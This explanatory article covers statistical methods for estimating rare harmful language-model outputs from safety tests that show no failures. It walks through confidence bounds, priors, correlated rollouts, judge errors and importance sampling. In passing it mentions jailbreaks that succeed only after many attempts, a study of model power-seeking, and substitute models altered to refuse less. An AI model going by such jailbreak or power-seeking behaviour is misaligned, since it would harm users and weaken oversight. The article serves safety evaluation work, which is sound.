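# Estimating the Rate of AI Harms Too Rare to Appear in Safety Tests

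## What rate is being estimated, and why can tests not reach it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. Before a developer releases a model, evaluators give it prepared questions and tasks and count how often it does something harmful. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a typical safety evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service process billions a day. A harm that occurs once in a million answers will almost never appear in an evaluation of that size but will appear regularly in use.

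Evaluators want to estimate the rate of such harms before release, using tests in which the harms never occurred. Reliability engineers, toxicologists and accident researchers faced the same problem decades earlier. The work on language models is recent, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as still in its infancy.

### Behaviour, judge and unit

An estimate needs a *target behaviour*, the specific kind of bad output or action whose rate is being estimated. The definition must be precise enough that instances can be counted, such as "usable instructions for making a particular toxic gas" rather than "unsafe answers". A *judge*, which may be a person, a second model or a few lines of code, then decides whether a given output qualifies.

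The estimated rate depends partly on the choice of judge. For dangerous chemicals, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, the probability of a telltale keyword within that sentence, and the share of sampled answers in which the keyword appeared anywhere. They point out that the exact-sentence measure misses the same instructions in a different word order. The keyword measure can wrongly count harmless answers that contain the word. False alarms are the most damaging errors when the behaviour is very rare. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, and the behaviour occurs once in a million outputs, false alarms will outnumber real cases by about a thousand to one.

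A *rollout* is one complete run of a model on a query or task. In a chat, it is a single answer. For an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, it is all the steps from instruction to finish. (Jones and colleagues instead use the word for a simulated sequence of many queries.) The *failure rate* is the probability of the target behaviour per stated unit, and the *exposure* is the number of those units that occur in use over a stated period.

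A developer could truthfully publish very different failure rates for the same model, depending on whether the rate is per output, per task or per user-year. Suppose a model produces the target behaviour in one output per million. In a chat service that returns one output for each query, the rate per query is also one in a million. An agent that generates 200 outputs per task fails in about one task in 5,000, if each output carries the same risk. The rate per user-year depends on how much people use the service. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts use in mid-2025 at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, from over 700 million weekly users. That is roughly 1,300 messages per user per year, or about one failure every 770 user-years.

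Published figures for exposure have the same defect. In autumn 2026 OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI apparently counted each question that triggers a web search, rather than each conversation, as one search, and that it did not give the source of its Google figure. Google reports the traffic its models receive from other companies' software in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Rijo (2026) gives the figure as nearly 32 billion a minute in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is some 46 trillion tokens a day, which could mean 46 billion requests of a thousand tokens each or 4.6 billion requests of ten thousand. Without the average length of a request, nobody can combine that figure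 with a failure rate per request.

Some products have no obvious query to count. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, are always on and act without a user prompt, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A rate per task or per hour of operation makes more sense for such agents.

### The chance of at least one failure

Let *p* be the failure rate per query and *n* the number of queries. Assume that the queries are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. A single query then passes without failure with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

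P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is very nearly e^(−*np*). When *np* is also small, the probability of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, is close to *np*, so doubling the number of queries roughly doubles the risk. Whether *np* is small or large, it is the expected number of failures, or the average over many batches of *n* queries.

With *p* at one in a million, the formula gives the following.

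| Number of queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 2,500,000,000 | 2,500 | practically 100% |

If a model fails on one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries would find no failures 999 times in 1,000. That result puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound is far above one in a million. If the same model then handles a million queries a day, its operators should expect one failure a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on any given day is 63%, since some days bring two or more and about 37% of days bring none.

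The last row of the table corresponds to one day of ChatGPT in mid-2025, when a one-in-a-million failure per message would have occurred every 35 seconds. The service has since grown to more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat. If each of them sent as many messages as users did in 2025, the daily total would now be a little over 4 billion. This is an extrapolation, and no published count supports it. It may be low, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people on individual plans send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. But a service that adds users this fast always has many beginners, who pull the average down.

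The formula's weak point is its assumption that requests are independent, because people copy prompts from one another. Suppose that one distinct query in a million always produces the target behaviour, that no other query ever does, and that users send each query a thousand times. A million requests then contain only a thousand distinct queries. The expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of any failure drops from 63% to 0.1%, and failures come in groups of a thousand. This difference matters to anyone who has to plan a response.

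### Scale, severity and distribution

The table shows a gap of *scale*, meaning that real use involves more trials of the same kind than testing does. Jones and colleagues isolate this gap by assuming that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and they point out that an evaluation can miss failures even then. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Evaluators might try it thousands of times without success, even though it would work after a million attempts in the real world.

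A bigger test could in principle close this gap, but the number of outputs needed rises quickly as failures become rarer. At a failure rate of one in a million, evaluators need a million outputs to expect a single failure and about a hundred million to estimate the rate to within about 10%, and a judge must examine each output. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of direct sampling highly inefficient, and most of the research consists of attempts to find more efficient methods.

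The *extrapolation distance* is the ratio between the lowest rate a test could observe and the rate being estimated. It is 1,000 for a 1,000-query test used to estimate a rate of one in a million. Jones and colleagues forecast from the riskiest queries in a test, and they could check their method only to about that distance because simulating a real deployment would have meant generating millions to billions of queries. At its 2025 volume, ChatGPT received 2.5 million times as many queries in a day as a 1,000-query test contains.

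A gap of *severity* is different in kind because the outcome is worse than any that evaluators have observed. A test can show that a model gives out dangerous instructions, but not whether a reader follows them or how many people suffer as a result. The same difficulty arises with agents. Jones and colleagues studied power-seeking by giving a model multiple-choice questions in which one option increased its power, and they caution that the answers might not reflect behaviour on more open-ended prompts. Picking that option harms nobody, and running the questionnaire a billion times would give a precise rate only for picking it. Estimating the rate of serious incidents from that figure requires an assumption about how often the minor event leads to the major one.

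The remaining gap is between the test distribution, which is the mix of inputs a model receives in evaluation, and the deployment distribution, which is the mix it receives in use. Jones and colleagues do not study this difference, but they give two reasons to expect one: adversaries adapt their queries to the specific model, and users apply models in new settings as capabilities grow. They add that a trial release to a small group of real users helps but does not cover changes over time.

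Those changes are large. In OpenAI's usage data, people had tried twice as many distinct kinds of task six months after signing up. The company's product lead said, according to The Free Press Journal, that users had moved into health and finance questions over the past year. Products change as well. OpenAI introduced dots in September 2026 and extended them to its $20-a-month plan in December. Dots can sign in to websites with the user's permission and, in the United States, make payments that the user confirms. A test set written for a chatbot a few months earlier would not cover these actions. If risky situations are ten times as common in use as in the test, the estimate will be a tenth of the true rate, and adding more queries from the old mix will make evaluators more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

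### Unusual outputs and unusual queries

A behaviour can be rare because the model seldom produces it in reply to any query, or because few queries provoke it. Distinguishing these cases requires the *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that a given query produces the target behaviour when the model's output is sampled once. The failure rate per query is the average elicitation probability over queries in the deployment distribution.

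Very different models can have the same average failure rate. For example, every query to model A, however innocent, might have an elicitation probability of one in a million, while in model B one query in a million produces the behaviour every time and the others never do. Both have a failure rate of one in a million. If evaluators take 1,000 queries and sample 1,000 outputs from each, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure with model A but only a 0.1% chance with model B, because repeating a harmless query to B reveals nothing. Repeated sampling therefore suits model A, as does a direct calculation from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. Model B requires a search among inputs, using a larger or better-chosen collection of queries.

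Real models lie somewhere between. Jones and colleagues found many queries with small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, below 0.01, among them jailbreaks that the model refused on most attempts. In one experiment they used 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model of 2024, and sampled 100 outputs from each. Where fewer than ten queries for a substance had produced anything harmful, they went up to 500 outputs per query. Even 500 samples will usually miss an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and probabilities of that size add up. For *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that at least one output shows the behaviour, which they call the aggregate risk, is

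1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the expected number of failures is ten and the aggregate risk is 99.995%. Jones and colleagues observed in their own data that the aggregate risk can be high even when no individual query is especially dangerous. A developer who only finds and blocks bad queries would miss this risk.

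Methods built for one source of rarity, rare outputs or rare prompts, may not work for the other. The summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes using 8 million generations to study outputs with properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples. That is far fewer generations than direct sampling would need, but this applies to outputs that are rare for a given prompt. A model's output probabilities don't show how often users send a given kind of prompt.

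### When a very low rate matters

Most rare failures are not worth estimating. If a chatbot made an arithmetic error that cost someone a dollar once in every billion messages, ChatGPT's users in 2025 would have lost a total of $2.50 a day. A low rate matters when a single event does enough harm to offset its rarity.

The expected damage per query from a failure is its rate multiplied by its cost. A slip that costs a dollar and happens once in a thousand queries causes the same expected damage as a catastrophe that costs ten billion dollars and happens once in ten trillion. At its 2025 volume, ChatGPT would need about eleven years to process ten trillion queries, so even several years without such a catastrophe would be weak evidence about whether the rate was above or below that level.

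The quantity to estimate also differs. For the slip, a developer wants the expected number of failures, because the losses add up, and it can measure that number after release and correct the model. But it needs to know before release how likely the catastrophe is to happen even once. Anthropic makes the same point about jailbreaks, saying that because one is likely to work eventually, testing before release is much less useful, especially where a single failure could be catastrophic.

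## What does a test with no failures show?

A test with no failures can only limit how high the failure rate might be. Statisticians express this limit as an *upper confidence bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a chosen confidence level.

### The rule of three

The bound follows from the chance, (1 − *p*)^*n*, that a model with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent queries. At the usual confidence level of 95%, it is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

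(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test runs n independent trials and none fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. The constant 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.7 at 50%.

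The bound means that a model with a failure rate above 3/*n* would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/*n*. The bound covers only random sampling error, one of several uncertainties in a published estimate, and it assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does in use.

When a test produces failures, evaluators can use the exact binomial bound, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson. This is the largest failure rate at which the test would still have at least a 5% chance of producing so few failures. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which applies the bound to language models that grade other models' answers, gives a short proof that it works. The chance of seeing few failures drops as the true rate rises, so the bound can fall below the true rate only when the test produces so few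 failures that the chance of getting that few was under 5%. For 10,000 trials, the bound is 3.0 in 10,000 with no failures, 4.7 with one and 6.3 with two. Many published intervals are two-sided and allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which raises the upper limit after *n* trials with no failures from 3/*n* to 3.7/*n*.

### How the prior decides the answer

An evaluator who does want the probability that the rate lies below some level needs a Bayesian estimate. This starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes which failure rates seemed plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the mean of the updated distribution is 1/(*n* + 2), and the probability that the next *m* trials are also clean is

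(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

When *m* equals *n*, this probability is just over one half. An evaluator with a uniform prior who has seen no failures in 10,000 trials should therefore put the chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 at just under one half.

A uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the model fails on more than half of all queries, which is implausible for a model close to release, so the prior is less neutral than it sounds. The table compares it with two alternatives after the same 10,000 trials with no failures. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in statistics, gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1. The third prior represents the view of an evaluator who expected a rate of around one in a million before the test.

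| Prior | Mean rate before the test | Mean rate after it | Chance that the next 10,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,002 | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,002 | 71% |
| Centred on one in a million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,010,000 | 99% |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 100, and that difference comes entirely from the choice of prior. If the test had found 100 failures, the uniform and Jeffreys priors would have given nearly the same estimates, 1.010% and 1.005%.

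Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked through a harder case. An engineer needs a program to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and has tested it for a thousand hours with no failures. In one of their examples, the engineer can conclude that the program meets the requirement only by having given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test. In another, the figure is 49.9%. The test therefore raised the engineer's estimate by only 4 percentage points in the first example and 0.1 in the second.

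Another approach is to try to remove the prior's influence by making it as vague as possible. This works when the test produces a reasonable number of failures, because the data then outweigh the prior. With no failures, the calculation no longer yields a valid probability distribution.

### The limits of reliability testing

Littlewood and Strigini had aircraft in mind, which are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. They cite a calculation that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An engineer with no prior belief about a program would need to test it for a billion hours without a failure to conclude that it has even odds of running for another billion without one.

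Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long engineers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would take 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

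Butler and Finelli then examined the obvious ways around the problem. Engineers can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to published data on six programs and found that waiting for the last bug to appear would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only when two are wrong at once. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and do so independently, the combined rate is about 3 in 100 million hours. If joint failures actually occur once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show none, and the engineers would claim a rate more than 300 times too low. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common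 than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Developers who put several filters around a language model and multiply their miss rates also assume that the failures are independent.

Language models have an advantage over flight computers because evaluators can run many copies at once, much faster than any single user would. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives only one input a day, but can process test inputs in a tenth of a second, would need just 1.32 years of testing. Grading the results cancels part of this gain. Butler and Finelli noted that checking whether an output is correct can take much longer than producing it.

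There is no such shortcut for cars that must be tested on real roads. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This figure comes from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

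By 2015 Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles without a death. That record alone puts an upper bound on their death rate of about 210 times the human rate. Injuries are much more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that a few million miles could be enough to compare the cars' injury rate with that of human drivers.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Since tests cannot supply enough evidence, any stronger claim has to rely on prior knowledge. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for that much detail. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and other reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires a less detailed prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

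The assessor states a target rate ε that the engineers aimed for and a confidence θ that they achieved it, for example "90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers". Support for θ can come from the record of earlier systems that passed similar checks, from simulation, or from the verification of a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop. The assessor also states the lowest rate that any real machine could achieve. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method reports the lowest confidence in the claim that any of them gives.

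After a clean test, the worst prior is easy to describe. It places all the favourable belief exactly at ε, the least impressive rate that still meets the target, and all the doubt just above the claimed bound *p*, where a clean test has the most trouble exposing it. To a close approximation, the odds that the true rate is below *p* are then

odds after the test = odds before the test × e^(*n*(*p* − ε))

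Zhao and colleagues tested the claim that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers, with a target death rate a hundred times lower than the human rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet the target has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% confident in the claim. That takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. At even odds, the formula gives 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure. The method therefore requires less testing than the rule of three only if the assessor can justify starting above even odds.

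The method also never supports a bound tighter than ε, however long the record without failures, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is lower. When failures do occur, it can require much more testing than the classical method. Zhao and colleagues calculated that supporting a claim of 8.72 deaths per billion miles after 43 deaths would take 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by the classical method.

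For language models, θ is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot yet prove the design of machine-learned components correct, so their argument relies on simple subsystems that engineers can verify separately. Earlier language models could provide a track record only if their developers had measured how often those models failed in use.

Frequent updates create another problem, because the clean record belongs to the old version. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and if the assessor is 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did. Old evidence also helps only up to a point. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational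 Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), the new setting has 200 clean trials of its own, and the assessor is 90% confident that it is no more dangerous than the old one. Adding 1,000 clean trials from the old setting raises confidence in the claim from 84.4% to 89.9%, where it levels off.

### Confidence through cautious operation

Regulators already let aircraft fly without the evidence needed to support a billion-hour claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) offers the justification that a new type of aircraft at first needs only enough evidence for six months in a small fleet, which exposes few people while confidence is low. If those months pass without failure, they count as evidence for the next six months in a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical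 Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that they tie each stage of deployment to a conservative lower bound on the chance of getting through a limited future period without failure.

The chance of continuing without a failure depends heavily on prior belief. Suppose a developer starts with a uniform prior on the failure rate, runs 10,000 trials without a failure, and then limits each stage of release so that it has a 95% chance of passing without one. The first stage can include 526 queries, and each later stage can be about 5% larger than the one before. After about 225 stages, the service will have handled a billion queries, but the chance of getting that far without a failure is only about one in 100,000, because the 5% risks accumulate. If the developer instead has good reason to think there is a 90% chance that the fault does not exist, the chance of seeing no failures is at least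 90%, however many queries the service handles.

The probability that a system will operate without failure in the future needs its own calculation. Zhao and colleagues warn that the prior that gives the worst case for one quantity may be too optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025) therefore derived the worst case for this probability in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

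### Repeated rollouts of the same prompts

All these calculations depend on the number of independent trials. A language model test often has far fewer independent trials than outputs, because evaluators commonly send each prompt many times.

The usual correction uses the within-prompt correlation ρ, which is 0 when rollouts of the same prompt are no more alike than rollouts of different prompts, and 1 when all rollouts of a prompt turn out the same way. With *m* rollouts per prompt, evaluators divide the total number of rollouts by the *design effect*:

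1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. If a test uses 100 prompts with 100 rollouts each, and the correlation between rollouts of the same prompt is 0.5, the design effect is 50.5. The 10,000 rollouts are then equivalent to about 198 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 1.5%. Running more rollouts per prompt would hardly help, because each prompt can contribute at most 1/ρ independent trials, which is two in this case.

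Correlations of this kind are common. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individuals by name, reports a within-prompt correlation of 0.258, which made its 2,400 responses equivalent to 407 independent ones. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, a correlation of 0.171 made 8,830 responses equivalent to about 1,716. Neither study concerned rare harms. Evaluators cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because its results do not vary, so they have to borrow a value from a more common behaviour or assume one.

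The correction is also only approximate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own elicitation probability drawn from a common distribution. For the example above, that model gives an upper bound of about 0.6%, which is lower than 1.5% but still about 20 times the naive figure. Similarity between different prompts can also reduce the effective size of a test set. If the set consists of groups of 25 related prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, its effective size is 29% of its nominal size.

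Some published methods ignore the correlation. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each output as an independent trial and extrapolates from the observed failures to sustained operation. This is reasonable if the service will keep receiving the tested prompts, but the bound is too tight if it will receive new ones.

Running each prompt repeatedly is still useful for finding the worst prompt in a set. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) illustrates this with JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests. It estimates a 90% probability that, for at least one of these requests, the tested model responds safely less than 2% of the time, which a single run per prompt could not have established.

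Evaluators who sample several responses to each prompt should report how many prompts led to a failure and how many responses were bad. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a failure. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the developer sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. The rate per response matters because users receive responses, and nobody can calculate it from that card.

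### Errors by the judge

A test may also show no failures because the judge missed them. If the judge catches a share *s* of real failures, the rule of three bounds only the rate of failures the judge would catch, so the bound on the true rate is 3/(*ns*). If the judge catches one failure in five, the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, reports roughly that performance. Its language-model judge recognised about 18% to 22% of the failure patterns and flagged nothing in one of the data sets. The study concludes that, without independent human data, a judge's rate of 0% places no limit on the true rate. The corrected bound would still hold with a reliable value for *s*, but measuring *s* requires real failures identified by humans, and a clean test provides none. Evaluators have to collect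 examples elsewhere or write them, and a judge may recognise those more easily than the failures that occur in use.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless outputs, then the share of outputs it flags is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language-model judges:

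*p* = (share flagged − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Suppose *f* is 0.1% and *s* is 90%. In 10,000 outputs, the judge should raise about ten false alarms. The estimate is 2.2 failures in 10,000 if the judge flags 12 outputs, and negative if it flags 8. Chance moves the count by about three in either direction, so neither result is much use for estimating a failure rate below one in a thousand.

A larger test reduces the chance variation, but the correction still depends on knowing the false-alarm rate, *f*, very precisely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) identifies this as the dominant problem for rare violations, because estimating a small *f* precisely requires many outputs that humans have confirmed as harmless. If the failure rate is one in a million and *f* is 0.1%, it would take about a billion such outputs just to make the uncertainty in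 *f* as small as the failure rate.

Adding more model judges helps less than adding independent judges would, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

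Reviewers can catch false alarms by reading everything the judge flags. A bound of one in a million requires three million clean outputs, and a judge with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag about 3,000 of them, which a small team could read. Missed failures are harder to rule out, since reviewers would have to look for them among the outputs the judge passed. If they read 3,000 of those at random and find no failures, then by the rule of three, up to one in a thousand of the passed outputs could still be failures.

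## Can rare outputs be made common and then reweighted?

*Importance sampling* can estimate a very low rate from fewer outputs than direct testing needs. Evaluators draw outputs from a substitute model that often produces the harmful behaviour, then scale down each harmful output by how many times more likely the substitute was to write it than the model under test was.

### The identity behind the method

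Take one query. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the target model, the one under test, answers with output *x*, and let *q*(*x*) be the same probability for the substitute. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the judge counts *x* as harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is the sum of *p*(*x*)*h*(*x*) over all possible outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

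Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the substitute, so evaluators can estimate it by drawing *k* such outputs, adding up the weights *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of the harmful ones and dividing by *k*. They can calculate *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) by multiplying the probabilities that each model assigns to the output's successive tokens.

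Suppose the only harmful output has a probability of 0.00001 under the target and 0.02 under the substitute. A thousand draws from the substitute give about 20 hits, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.02, or 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00001, the correct answer. The number of hits typically varies by about 4.4, so the estimate has a typical error of 22%. Direct sampling would need about two million outputs to get the same error.

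If the substitute can produce every harmful output that the target can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability. The choice of substitute determines how much single estimates vary around that average. An ideal substitute would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability, and a single draw would give the exact answer. Evaluators can't build this substitute without already knowing the answer, so they look for an approximation.

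Approximations get worse as outputs get longer, because differences between the two models multiply across tokens. If the substitute gives each token of a 100-token answer 1.1 times the probability the target does, the whole answer is nearly 14,000 times as likely under the substitute. Weights can vary so much that a few outputs determine the estimate.

### A harm that the substitute misses

Suppose the example also has a second harmful output, with a probability of 0.0001 under the target but only 0.0000001 under the substitute. The true elicitation probability is then 0.00011. A thousand draws from the substitute have a one-in-10,000 chance of including the second output, so nearly every run still gives about 20 hits and an estimate of 0.00001, which is 11 times too low.

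The error doesn't show in the results. All the hits have the same weight, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 1.4 in 100,000, far below the true value of 11 in 100,000. Repeating the run gives much the same answer. The method is still unbiased, but only because one run in 10,000 draws the second output. In that run, the second output has a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 1, which would mean that the model is almost certain to cause harm.

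Large errors are therefore much more likely to be underestimates. An estimate that is never negative and is correct on average can exceed 20 times the true value in at most 5% of runs, because more frequent overshoots would pull the average too high. No similar limit applies to underestimates. Importance sampling can thus support a lower bound on the elicitation probability, but a developer who wants to release a model needs an upper bound. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate leads to false alarms and wasted auditing.

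Evaluators can guard against missed harms by also sampling from the target directly. A harmful output that the substitute neglects would stand out by its very large weight. With 30,000 direct samples, they would have a 95% chance of seeing the second output in the example. If they found no such output in *n* samples, they could use the rule of three to bound the total probability of neglected harms at about 3/*n*. Direct sampling alone gives the same bound, so a tighter one requires assuming that the substitute covers every kind of harm the target can produce.

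### Ten thousand answers to the same query

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of importance sampling on harmful outputs. The test used five open models, whose weights (the numbers that define a model) anyone can download, and 313 harmful queries without jailbreaks from the public StrongREJECT collection.

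They first tested how many harmful outputs a normal evaluation misses, without using importance sampling. For each query, they took the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. A small language model trained for the purpose scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, single answer | Queries with at least one, 10,000 answers |
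|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the number rises from one query to 56. The ranking of models can also change. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per query.

These figures are very sensitive to false alarms by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 50,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one of 10,000 answers for about 18% of queries, which would account for the entire Olmo-3-7B result. The higher figures for the Llama and Qwen models are harder to explain this way, unless the judge makes more mistakes on their answers.

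False alarms distort the estimate even more in importance sampling. In the example with one harmful output, the average harmless output has a weight of about 1, compared with 0.0005 for the harmful one. One false alarm in 1,000 draws would therefore add about 0.001 to the estimate, a hundred times the correct answer. Evaluators can limit this error by having a person read the few flagged outputs with the largest weights.

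### Choosing the substitute

Angell and colleagues made their substitute models by altering the target model so that it refused harmful requests less often. They could vary the strength of the alteration and how much the original model contributed to each answer. A weakly altered model resembles the target and so produces few harmful answers. Strengthening the alteration produces more, but they may be unlike those the target would write, which makes the weights erratic.

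To find the best compromise, they generated trial answers to 10% of the queries, using a random assortment of settings. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the assortment, then chose the setting that made the heavily weighted answers most probable. This is called the cross-entropy method. It needs no new samples for each setting, because the same trial answers can be run through any candidate to get their probabilities. They then used one substitute for all of a target model's queries. In tests with 500 draws per query, the chosen substitute gave smaller errors for every target model than substitutes with the other strengths of alteration they tried.

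This procedure can only learn from harms that appear in the trial answers. If none of the altered models tends to write a certain kind of harmful output, nothing in those answers will steer the search toward a setting that would. Blending in some of the original model gives every output the target could produce a positive probability under the substitute. But the second output in the example also had a positive probability, and a thousand draws would almost certainly have missed it.

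### How accurate were the estimates?

Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 draws per query with direct estimates from 10,000 samples and found that most agreed closely. They report that, overall, their method matches the accuracy of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 draws are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

They repeated the comparison on two of the models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), using 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

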